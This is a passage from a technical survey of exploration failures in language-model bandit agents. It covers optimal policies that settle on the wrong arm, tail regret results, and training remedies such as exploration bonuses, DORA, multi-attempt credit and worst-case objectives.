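A small test can even lead a researcher to choose the version with the worse average regret. Suppose a researcher compares two versions of an agent, one that always tries the new arm and one that never does, on 64 episodes of the worked example, each 50 rounds long. On average, the new arm is good in only two or three of the 64 episodes. If it is good in fewer than two, the version that never tries it has the lower total regret. This happens 27% of the time, although the version that always tries it is better on average. With 300-round episodes, the chance falls to 7%.

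It is unclear how much this affected the published models, because Chen and colleagues report suffix failures only for the versions they kept. Counting failures in all the saved versions would isolate the effect without further training.

### Optimal policies that settle on the wrong arm

Giving up on the best arm can be optimal even for an agent that plays forever. *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a shop that chooses between two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. The shop faces an endless stream of customers and maximizes its expected discounted profit. Under the best policy, it eventually charges only one price, which is sometimes the less profitable one.

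Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a broader class of problems, also with an infinite horizon and discounting. Under general conditions, the agent's beliefs settle, but not necessarily on the truth. Learning the truth is optimal in some cases and not in others. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, found that discounting also leads to incomplete learning in bandits where an arm's rewards don't depend on earlier pulls and the agent learns about an arm only by pulling it.

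The reason is easiest to see from the form of the best policy. With a constant discount and independent arms, it gives each arm a number called the Gittins index and pulls the arm with the highest one. The index is the guaranteed payment per round that would be just as attractive as having the arm available to pull. For the untried arm in the worked example, it equals

$$\frac{0.04}{1 - 0.96\,\gamma}$$

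The new arm's index is 0.45 at a discount factor of 0.95, 0.51 at 0.96 and 0.81 at 0.99. The known arm's index is 0.5, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 never tries the new arm.

An arm's index depends only on that arm's own record, and so does the formula that the 7B model wrote after expert-agreement RL. In this respect the formula is closer to the optimal rule for discounted rewards than to UCB. This doesn't make it optimal, because the size of the bonus also matters and the model was trained to agree with UCB, not to maximise discounted reward.

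These results require a discount factor below 1. They show only that the probability of settling on a worse arm is above zero. That probability shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1 and further testing becomes worthwhile.

### Average regret and its tail

Even without discounting, an algorithm can have very low average regret and still risk very large losses. Fan and Glynn (2021) prove this in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* for algorithms with the lowest possible long-run average regret.

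Their main theorem considers one fixed bandit as the horizon $T$ grows. All the arms' reward distributions belong to the same one-parameter family, such as normal distributions with a known common variance, and no two arms have the same mean. For any such bandit, a classical lower bound limits how rarely a consistently good algorithm can pull the inferior arms. The average number of pulls has to grow at least as fast as a certain multiple of $\log T$. Fan and Glynn call an algorithm optimized if it reaches this bound on every bandit in the family. For Gaussian rewards, any optimized algorithm then satisfies

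$$P\left(N_2(T) > x\right) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

where $N_2(T)$ is the number of pulls of the second-best arm and $x$ can be anything from a small power of $T$ to almost $T$ itself. The approximation holds on a logarithmic scale, so it leaves out factors that grow more slowly than any power of $x$.

The probability of spending a fixed share of the episode on the wrong arm therefore falls only about as fast as $1/T$, while the loss in such an episode is proportional to $T$. Multiplying the two shows that these rare failures add no more to average regret than ordinary exploration does, so the average hardly reflects the danger. Preventing them requires more exploration in every episode. Fan and Glynn show that a UCB algorithm that explores twice as much lowers the probability of regret above $x$ from about $1/x$ to about $1/x^2$, but roughly doubles the regret from ordinary exploration.

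Large regret usually begins with unlucky early rewards from the best arm. A number of poor rewards proportional to $\log T$ is enough to make that arm look bad, because the algorithm then stops pulling it. For an inferior arm to stay ahead through luck, its rewards would have to stay unusually high over a number of pulls proportional to $T$. Fan and Glynn also prove that in runs with large regret, the observed averages for the inferior arms are still accurate, so the error is in the estimate for the best arm.

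Bernoulli rewards carry less risk. For KL-UCB, a version of UCB that adapts its bonus to the reward distribution, the probability falls as $x^{-\kappa}$ with

$$\kappa = \frac{\log(1 - \mu_1)}{\log(1 - \mu_2)}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the best mean and $\mu_2$ the second best. For means of 0.6 and 0.4, $\kappa$ is about 1.8, so doubling $x$ cuts the probability by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 2. The closer the two means are, the closer $\kappa$ gets to 1.

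Chen and colleagues' UCB teacher doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because it explores too little. For Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, the optimized constant is $C = \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Their constant of 0.5 would suit a variance of only 1/8. Fan and Glynn show that when the best arm's rewards vary more than the algorithm assumes, average regret can grow as a power of $T$ rather than as $\log T$. $C = 0.5$ still does well over 300 rounds, which are too few for this weakness to show much.

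In *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) work out how much extra average regret an algorithm must accept to make large losses very rare. They assume arm means between 0 and 1 and noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. They bound an algorithm's average regret using two exponents, ignoring logarithmic factors. On the worst bandit for each horizon $T$, average regret grows no faster than $T^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ at least 1/2 and below 1. On any fixed bandit, it grows no faster than $T^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and $\alpha$.

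For a fixed bandit and a horizon $T$ that the algorithm knows in advance, the lowest achievable probability of regret well above $T^\beta$ shrinks roughly as $\exp(-T^\beta)$. If $\beta$ is 0, as for algorithms with logarithmic regret, the probability does not shrink exponentially. If $\beta$ is 1/2, it shrinks as $\exp(-\sqrt{T})$, far faster than $1/T$. But this faster decay comes with average regret of up to about $\sqrt{T}$, even on easy bandits where logarithmic regret is possible.

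Knowing the horizon also makes large regret less likely. If the algorithm doesn't know it, the probability of regret above $x$ shrinks only as $\exp(-x^\beta)$. For $\beta = 1/2$ and a regret of $\sqrt{T}$, the exponent is then $T^{1/4}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ when the horizon is known. A language model has the same disadvantage if its prompt leaves out the horizon.

Both papers analyse designed algorithms on fixed bandits over long horizons, so their results can't be used to predict how often a model trained on 50-round episodes will fail. But they do show that an algorithm with near-optimal average regret can still suffer large losses.

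### Whether early exploitation is an error

One defence of the trained models is that early exploitation is the right policy for their training objective. Lange and Sprekeler's networks support this, since ignoring an uncertain arm was the best policy when little time remained. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another agent, trained on bandits with related arms, that learned to make one exploratory pull and, if that brought no reward, only exploit from then on. This was the best strategy for those bandits, and the classical algorithms didn't match it.

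The defence also applies to some choices in the Gaussian tasks. In the two-arm example from the section on expert agreement, the leading arm has a mean of 1.0 and the other arm returned 0.0 on its only pull. Pulling the other arm again earns 1 less on average than pulling the leading arm. Even if that pull revealed the arm's true mean, the information would add only about 0.025 to the expected reward per later round, or 0.48 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. An agent that maximizes discounted reward should therefore never pull that arm again. Without discounting, a fixed test of three pulls would increase expected total reward only with at least about 400 rounds left, though a test that could stop after a bad first result would need fewer.

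Greedy play can also work well when there are many arms. If the arms' means are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two best is 0.17 with five arms and 0.01 with a hundred. With a hundred arms and 300 rounds, an agent has only three pulls per arm, so it can't reliably identify the best one. Settling on a good arm is a sensible goal, but it would count as a suffix failure if that arm isn't the best.

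Varied contexts help a greedy agent in a different way. In a film recommendation task, the film with the highest predicted rating changes from viewer to viewer, so a greedy agent keeps collecting information about many films without deliberately exploring. This works only if viewers differ enough that each film sometimes has the highest predicted rating. A plain bandit has no such variation, so once a greedy agent drops an arm, it doesn't return to it.

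The argument that early exploitation maximises average reward fits some training methods better than others. The 7B model trained on raw rewards was less greedy than the Greedy baseline over the first 50 rounds, its training horizon, and earned less, so it hadn't found the best policy for average reward over that period. In expert-agreement RL, ignoring an arm that UCB would return to is an error under the training objective, even if it raises the average reward.

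Whatever the training objective was, early exploitation can become a failure when the agent's use differs from it. The simplest case is running the agent for more rounds than it was trained on. In the worked example, an agent trained on 20-round episodes correctly learns never to try the new arm, but over 300 rounds the same policy loses 5.5 on average and 150 when the new arm is good.

A change in the tasks can have the same effect. If the new arm is good in 10% of episodes instead of 4%, trying it is worthwhile when more than eight rounds remain, and an agent that still ignores it loses about 2 in reward per 50-round episode. Harder tasks also have noisier rewards, so one bad result is a weaker reason to drop an arm.

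The third case is an application where bad episodes do disproportionate harm. Early exploitation can then be wrong even on the training tasks at the training horizon, as in the 20-round version of the example.

| Policy over 20 rounds | Average regret | Average regret of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Never try the new arm | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Try it first | 0.48 | 0.5 |

Average regret is 0.08 lower if the policy never tries the arm than if it tries it first, but trying it first cuts regret in the worst episodes by a factor of eight. A company choosing between advertisements might reasonably accept a policy that never tries the arm, because its losses average out over many campaigns, while a hospital choosing between treatments would have good reason to prefer one that tries it first.

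## Rewards and training schemes that keep exploration going

The best-tested remedies make a model try more arms or choose more randomly. But a model that tries an arm once can still drop it after one bad reward, and choosing more randomly can reduce suffix failures without improving play. Most remedies that directly target the abandoning of arms have only been proposed.

### Trying every arm

Schmied and colleagues compared seven exploration aids on Gaussian bandits with ten arms and 50 rounds. They measured coverage and regret, not suffix failures. The simplest aid, one forced pull of every arm at the start of each episode, improved performance the most. For these pulls, a program picks an untried arm and supplies a stock line of reasoning, which the model can also train on. With this aid, Gemma 2 27B came close to UCB's regret. The arms' means are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the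 ten forced pulls add only about 4.1 to the regret on average.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that models choose well once they have enough information. Matching UCB over 50 rounds is weak evidence for this, because Greedy also matched it in tests by Chen and colleagues. On a nine-armed Bernoulli task that Gurjar and colleagues used, Greedy pulled every arm at least once but still had suffix failures in 52% of episodes.

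Another of the seven aids changes the training reward, giving the model an extra 1 whenever it pulls an arm it hasn't yet tried in that episode. Coverage rose to 70%, compared with 50% under ordinary reinforcement learning, and regret fell. The trained model tries more arms without a program forcing it to.

No two means differ by more than 1, so this bonus offsets the expected loss from any first pull, and an agent that maximized the altered reward would try all ten arms. The model fell well short of that, even though the bonus arrives immediately and requires no credit assignment over many rounds. The noise in each reward is as large as the bonus, which may have slowed learning.

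The size of the bonus must also suit the task. With 100 arms and 50 rounds, the same bonus would reward the model for trying a new arm every round and never using what it had found.

The other five aids had mixed effects on coverage:

- Epsilon-greedy replaced 10% of choices with random ones, in training and in testing.
- Context randomization reshuffled the arm labels every round, so that a preference for a word such as "blue" couldn't keep the model on one arm.
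- A summary added each arm's count and average to the raw history.
- Self-correction asked the model to review its first answer, and trained it only on the revised one.
- Self-consistency collected 16 answers and took a majority vote.

A majority vote can reduce exploration. If each answer has a 30% chance of naming a given exploratory arm, that arm wins an outright majority of 16 votes less than 3% of the time.

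Neither forced first pulls nor a first-pull bonus directly helps when the model drops an arm after one bad draw. In the ten-pull episode from the first section, the agent tried all three arms, so it would have collected the bonus three times. Nothing would then have encouraged it to go back to A, the best arm, which had returned 0 on its only pull.

Forcing more pulls of each arm makes such mistakes rarer but adds regret in every episode. When the gap between the two best arms equals the average gap in Chen and colleagues' Gaussian training tasks, the second-best arm has the higher observed average reward 32% of the time after one pull of each, 14% after five and 7% after ten. On the five-armed training tasks, each extra round of pulling every arm adds about 5.8 to the regret.

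### Random pulls and DORA Explorer

Chen and colleagues' baselines included an epsilon-greedy algorithm that made 10% of its choices at random throughout. It had no suffix failures in 64 episodes. But over 300 rounds it pulled the best arm only 67.6% of the time, compared with 71.7% for Greedy, and it earned 0.90 per pull, compared with Greedy's 1.01.

The lack of failures follows largely from how suffix failures are defined. One accidental pull of the best arm in the last 151 rounds is enough to avoid a suffix failure, whether or not the agent learns anything from it. With five arms, random choices land on the best arm in 2% of all rounds, so an agent that otherwise ignored that arm would have only a 5% chance of missing it throughout those 151 rounds.

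Gurjar and colleagues tested a version that starts by choosing randomly 10% of the time and lowers that rate by 1% of its current value after each pull. On average, it makes about ten random choices over 500 rounds, fewer than one of them in the second half. It had suffix failures in 23% of episodes, about half of Greedy's 46.5%, but its regret was only slightly lower (45.0 compared with 48.5).

Their own method, DORA, also adds randomness without training, but it uses the model's preferences to decide which options to favor. The model first lists up to 20 candidate actions. A program scores each one by how probable its tokens were according to the model, with a small penalty if some tokens were much less probable than others. It then draws an action with probability

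$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda s_{a'}}}$$

where $s_a$ is the score of action $a$. In the bandit tests, $\lambda$ starts at 0, which makes all candidates equally likely, and rises to 40, at which point the top-scoring candidate nearly always wins. The rise is slow at first. A quarter of the way through an episode, the top candidate is at most twice as likely as the lowest-scoring one. Halfway through, it is at most about 20 times as likely.

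The table shows results on Bernoulli tasks, with suffix failures counted from the midpoint. The language models answered without written reasoning.

| Task | Agent | Suffix failures | Best-arm frequency | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 200 rounds | Qwen 2.5 7B, temperature 0 | 90% | 10.0% | 36.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B with DORA | 0% | 63.4% | 14.7 |
| | UCB | 1.7% | 65.8% | 13.7 |
| 5 arms, 500 rounds | Llama 3.1 8B, falling temperature | 0% | 69.8% | 37.2 |
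| | Llama 3.1 8B with DORA | 0% | 70.3% | 28.7 |
| | UCB | 1.1% | 82.4% | 17.6 |
| 9 arms, 500 rounds | Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 95% | 5.0% | 131.3 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B with DORA | 5% | 50.2% | 45.9 |
| | Greedy | 52% | 45.0% | 46.7 |
| | UCB | 3% | 65.0% | 30.8 |

Chen and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Before training, it had no suffix failures when it reasoned in writing on their Gaussian tasks. A different prompt and task raised the failure rate to 90%.

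This is the most direct evidence that a remedy reduces abandonment in a language model, but it comes from only 20 runs per setting. No failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17%. DORA's slow schedule, like epsilon-greedy, also makes a few late pulls of the best arm likely whatever the model has learned. The improvements in best-arm frequency and regret are therefore more informative than the failure counts. On the nine-armed task, DORA had far fewer failures than Greedy but almost the same regret, so over 500 rounds the extra exploration added about as much regret as it prevented.

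A schedule with lower regret can have more failures. With Llama 3.1 8B over 200 rounds, one setting gave a regret of 13.8 with one failure in 20 runs, and another gave 15.3 with none. Gurjar and colleagues chose the setting without failures. One failure is too few to establish a difference between the settings. But selecting a setting, or a saved version of a trained model, by regret alone can introduce a bias, and counting failures as well guards against it.

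DORA needs access to token probabilities, which most closed models don't provide, and its bandit schedule requires a known horizon. In a text game, it used about twice as many tokens as a prompt that encouraged exploration. Gurjar and colleagues suggest DORA could in principle run on top of a fine-tuned model. Chen and colleagues' trained 7B models would be natural models to test this on.

### A bonus for neglected arms

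To bring an agent back to an arm it has dropped, a training bonus has to grow while the arm goes unpulled. UCB's exploration bonus does this, so one possible design adds it to the training reward:

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(a_t)}}$$

This is an untested sketch. In the two-arm example from the section on expert agreement, the leading arm averages 1.0 and the neglected arm returned 0.0 on its only pull. The table shows the expected training reward in the next round from pulling the neglected arm minus that from pulling the leader, with $c = 0.5$.

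| Total pulls so far | With a first-pull bonus | With the growing bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.00 | −0.49 |
| 50 | −1.00 | −0.15 |
| 125 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 300 | −1.00 | +0.13 |

In this example, the growing bonus favors a return to the other arm only after about 125 pulls, so it would have no effect in 50-round training episodes. Longer episodes would fix that but require many more replies. If the history is summarized, a program could avoid those extra replies by starting training episodes from an invented history in which the leading arm has 149 pulls and the other arm has one, with a bad result.

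The incentive of +0.13 is also small compared with the noise in the rewards, which have a standard deviation of 1. Replacing the random reward $r_t$ with the arm's average so far would remove this noise. If training also gave no credit for later rounds, the best policy would be UCB. Unlike the all-or-nothing reward for agreeing with UCB, this reward would distinguish a near miss from a bad mistake.

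A similar bonus has helped train models to reason. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model earns a bonus of $\sqrt{1/N}$ for an answer it has already given $N$ times to the same question during training. To prevent "bonus hacking", the bonus changes the answer's probability only indirectly, through the reasoning that leads to it. A bandit version would have to restart the count in every episode, because arm 3 in one bandit is unrelated to arm 3 in the next. Its bonus also wouldn't grow while an arm goes unpulled, a weakness it would share with the formula that Chen and colleagues' Bernoulli model wrote.

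Counting how often each option has been tried is enough to measure novelty with five arms, but it stops working when there are too many possible outputs. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead estimates novelty from the model's hidden states, its internal numerical representation of the text.

An exploration bonus doesn't always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a document-search agent an extra reward of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had found. The agent trained without the bonus improved more, but the comparison is uneven because the run with the bonus stopped at step 700 of 1,000. The agent also already varied its searches a lot before training, which left the bonus little to add. The 3B version of Qwen 2.5, which was greedy from the start, would have more to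 gain.

### Credit across several attempts

Jiang and colleagues used a method called LaMer to train models over sequences of up to three attempts. Each attempt starts from the same position, and the sequence ends when one succeeds. The prompt for each later attempt includes a record of the earlier ones and the model's reflections on them.

The return for an action in attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n} g_0^{(m)}$$

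where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward still to come in the current attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the reward from a whole later attempt and $\gamma$ is 0.6 by default. A first attempt that fails but reveals something useful can therefore earn credit from a later success. The reflections are trained in the same way, on the reward that follows in the next attempt.

The table compares Qwen3-4B trained with LaMer to the same model trained with the strongest standard method in the study. Both methods used the same number of attempts per training update.

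| Task | Standard, first attempt | Standard, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the standard method on the first attempt but better within three. If a first-attempt success counts as 1 and the value is multiplied by 0.6 for each further attempt, LaMer scores 0.60 on Minesweeper and the standard method 0.54, so LaMer's later successes outweigh its weaker start there. The paper's abstract swaps the gains on the two tasks.

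The model also did better on kinds of household tasks it hadn't trained on, with success rates of 81.0% and 50.2%, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for standard training. The attempts have to run one after another, so training took about twice as long.

These results only partly transfer to bandits. Raw-reward RL on a bandit already gives credit for later pulls of the same arms, and this is the kind of credit LaMer adds to the games. Chen and colleagues' 7B models were trained with that credit and still became greedier.

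The games also give more reliable feedback than bandit tasks do. A mine that the agent hits in one attempt is still there in the next, whereas one bad reward from a bandit arm can be chance. The agent can therefore learn from a failure in the games without having to doubt its first impression. In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the gain there must come from correcting plans, not from uncovering hidden information.

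The general idea could still help when training episodes are too short. In the previous section's example, trying a new arm loses 0.46 at once and gains 0.02 in each later round. The gain adds up to only 0.38 over the rest of a 20-round episode, so trying the arm isn't worthwhile. If the agent then plays two more 20-round episodes on the same bandit and remembers what it found, the total gain rises to 0.76 with LaMer's discount of 0.6, and trying the arm becomes the better choice.

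When LaMer carried over only the reflections, success within three attempts was higher than when it carried over only the record of play, by 21.6 percentage points on Sokoban, 11.0 on Minesweeper and 3.5 on Webshop. This suggests another experiment for Chen and colleagues' bandit tasks, where the prompt leaves out earlier reasoning. The model could write a short note for the next round, which would preserve a plan that the counts and averages alone can't express.

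### Varied tasks and the order of reasoning

Training on a single kind of bandit can teach a model habits that suit only that kind. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar et al., 2025) uses diverse tasks instead. According to Jiang and colleagues, the method collects records of play across these tasks and fine-tunes a model on them so that it learns general exploration strategies. Jiang and colleagues object that learning from stored records limits a model to imitation.

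That limit need not be serious on bandits, since imitation was enough for Chen and colleagues' supervised 7B model to explore about as much as UCB. The choice of training records matters more. If a program keeps only the most successful episodes, it can include some that succeeded because an early commitment was lucky, as with fine-tuning on low-regret episodes. Mixing tasks doesn't remove that problem, but tasks where early commitment usually fails would provide fewer of these lucky episodes.

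Another approach changes the order in which the model writes its action and its reasoning. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, found that a model's choice of action varies less after it has reasoned in writing, because the reasoning often settles the choice. In their first stage of training, the model names an action and then writes the reasoning. In the second stage, it returns to the usual order and reasons first.

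With Qwen 2.5 7B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the two-stage method raised the success rate to 86%, compared with 78% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Raising the temperature gave 80%, and rewarding varied output directly gave 82%. On the shopping tasks, the two-stage method reached 69%, compared with 65% for ordinary training.

The method may not suit bandits. Gemma 2 tried far fewer arms when it answered without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B kept repeating one arm even at temperature 1. For these models, naming the arm first could leave less exploration for training to reinforce. An agent can also vary its choices among three arms and never return to a neglected fourth.

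### Reweighting and harder tasks

Chen and colleagues propose two directions for future work. One is to replay experiences with more weight on informative or surprising ones. The other is to train on adversarial tasks, or on tasks of increasing difficulty, that require planning far ahead.

Weighting each pull by the information it provides would considerably increase the weight on arms with few pulls. In the Gaussian tasks, the second pull of an arm gives about 20 times as much information about the arm's mean as the fiftieth. Weighting by surprise would be less reliable, because an unexpected reward is often just noise. For an arm with 49 pulls, noise accounts for 98% of the expected squared difference between the next reward and the best prediction of it.

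Reweighting could also backfire in reinforcement learning. With a discount factor of 0.95, trying the new arm in the worked example has a net value of at most −0.08, so giving that pull more weight would teach the model to avoid it faster. The discount factor or the horizon would have to change before reweighting could help. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this risk because it trains the model to imitate every example.

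*Learning to Explore* (2026) applies a related idea to agents in interactive environments. It rewards exploration that makes the right decision more likely, and treats further exploration as wasteful once the agent can decide correctly. That condition would be harder to apply to a bandit, where an agent can look certain because of a few lucky rewards.

Harder tasks keep exploration going by changing which policy is best on average. In the 20-round version of the worked example, trying the new arm would become worthwhile if it were good in 5% of episodes instead of 4%. A small change in the mix of training tasks can therefore reverse the best policy.

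Choosing training tasks by their true means and noise levels, without looking at the rewards drawn, avoids teaching the model a false pattern. If a program instead simulated Greedy on many bandits and kept only the episodes where Greedy failed, the best arm would tend to start badly in those episodes, and a model trained on them might learn that a bad first reward is a sign of a good arm.

### Training for the worst episodes

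Instead of average regret, training could minimize the average regret of the worst episodes, the tail measure described in the section on abandonment. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out such an objective for ordinary replies. For each prompt, it takes the average reward among the worst fraction $\alpha$ of replies, then averages over prompts. A bandit version would have to score whole episodes, and it could take one of two forms:

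$$\mathbb{E}_b\left[\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{Regret} \mid b)\right] \quad \text{or} \quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{Regret})$$

where $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average regret of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and $b$ is a bandit. The form on the left finds the worst episodes on each bandit separately, like the objective for replies. The form on the right pools episodes from all bandits.

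The difference matters in the 20-round example. The worst outcome there depends on the bandit, not on luck within the episode, so the form on the left equals average regret, which is lower if the agent never tries the new arm. The form on the right is lower if the agent tries it first.

Using the same objective as for replies would therefore keep the policy that never tries the arm. Pooling the episodes would select the policy that does try it, but would also focus training on bandits that are hard for every agent, unless the score adjusts for difficulty.

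Either form uses few of the available episodes. If $\alpha$ is 10%, that is about six of the 64 in each of Chen and colleagues' training iterations. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the same problem for language models and trains a separate sampler to find bad outputs. In a simulated bandit, a program could produce bad episodes with less computation by giving the best arm an unlucky first reward more often, then giving those episodes less weight to correct for the change.

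Studies of reasoning disagree on whether training should avoid risk or seek it. *RiskPO* (2025) attributes stronger exploration to a risk-averse objective, while *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a risk-seeking one that gives extra weight to the most successful answers. In reasoning tasks, exploring means finding different solutions to a problem, and one excellent attempt can be worth many failures.

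A risk-seeking objective can reward early commitment in a bandit. In the 25-round example from the section on supervised fine-tuning, a careful agent has a regret of 2.1, while a reckless one commits at random and has a regret of 0, 5 or 12.5 with equal probability. The usual exponential form of the objective, at a strength of 1, gives the careful agent a score of −2.1 and the reckless one a score of −1.1. The reckless agent therefore scores higher, although its average regret is almost three times as high.

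### Which remedy fits which cause

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Cost or risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forced pull of every arm | Arms never tried | One pull per arm in every episode | Largest gain of seven aids with Gemma 2, no failure counts |
| Bonus of 1 for a first pull | Arms never tried, rare exploration in training | Retraining, and the bonus must suit the task | Coverage up from 50% to 70%, no failure counts |
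| Constant random pulls | Arms dropped too early | Permanent loss of reward | No failures in 64 episodes of the algorithm, but fewer best-arm pulls than Greedy |
| DORA | Early commitment in untrained models | More tokens, access to token probabilities, known horizon | Failures down from 90% to 0% in 20 runs with Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Credit across attempts | Short horizon, no credit for later attempts | About twice the training time | Gains of 12 to 19 points on two games and a shopping task |
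| Training on varied tasks | Habits that suit one kind of task | A broad set of tasks, and lucky episodes may get in | Fine-tuning on records from diverse tasks |
| Acting before reasoning | Reasoning that narrows the choice of action | An extra training stage | Gains on household and shopping tasks |
| Choosing settings by failures as well as regret | Selection by lowest regret | More test episodes | One choice of schedule for DORA |
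| Bonus that grows with neglect | Arms dropped after a bad draw | Longer episodes or invented histories | Proposal |
| More weight on informative pulls | Rare exploration in training | Can suppress exploration if later rewards count too little | Proposal |
| Harder or graded tasks | Tasks where exploring rarely pays | Too much exploration on ordinary tasks | Proposal |
| Training for the worst episodes | Averaging over tasks | Uses few episodes, may favor hard bandits | Tested on reasoning, a proposal for bandits |
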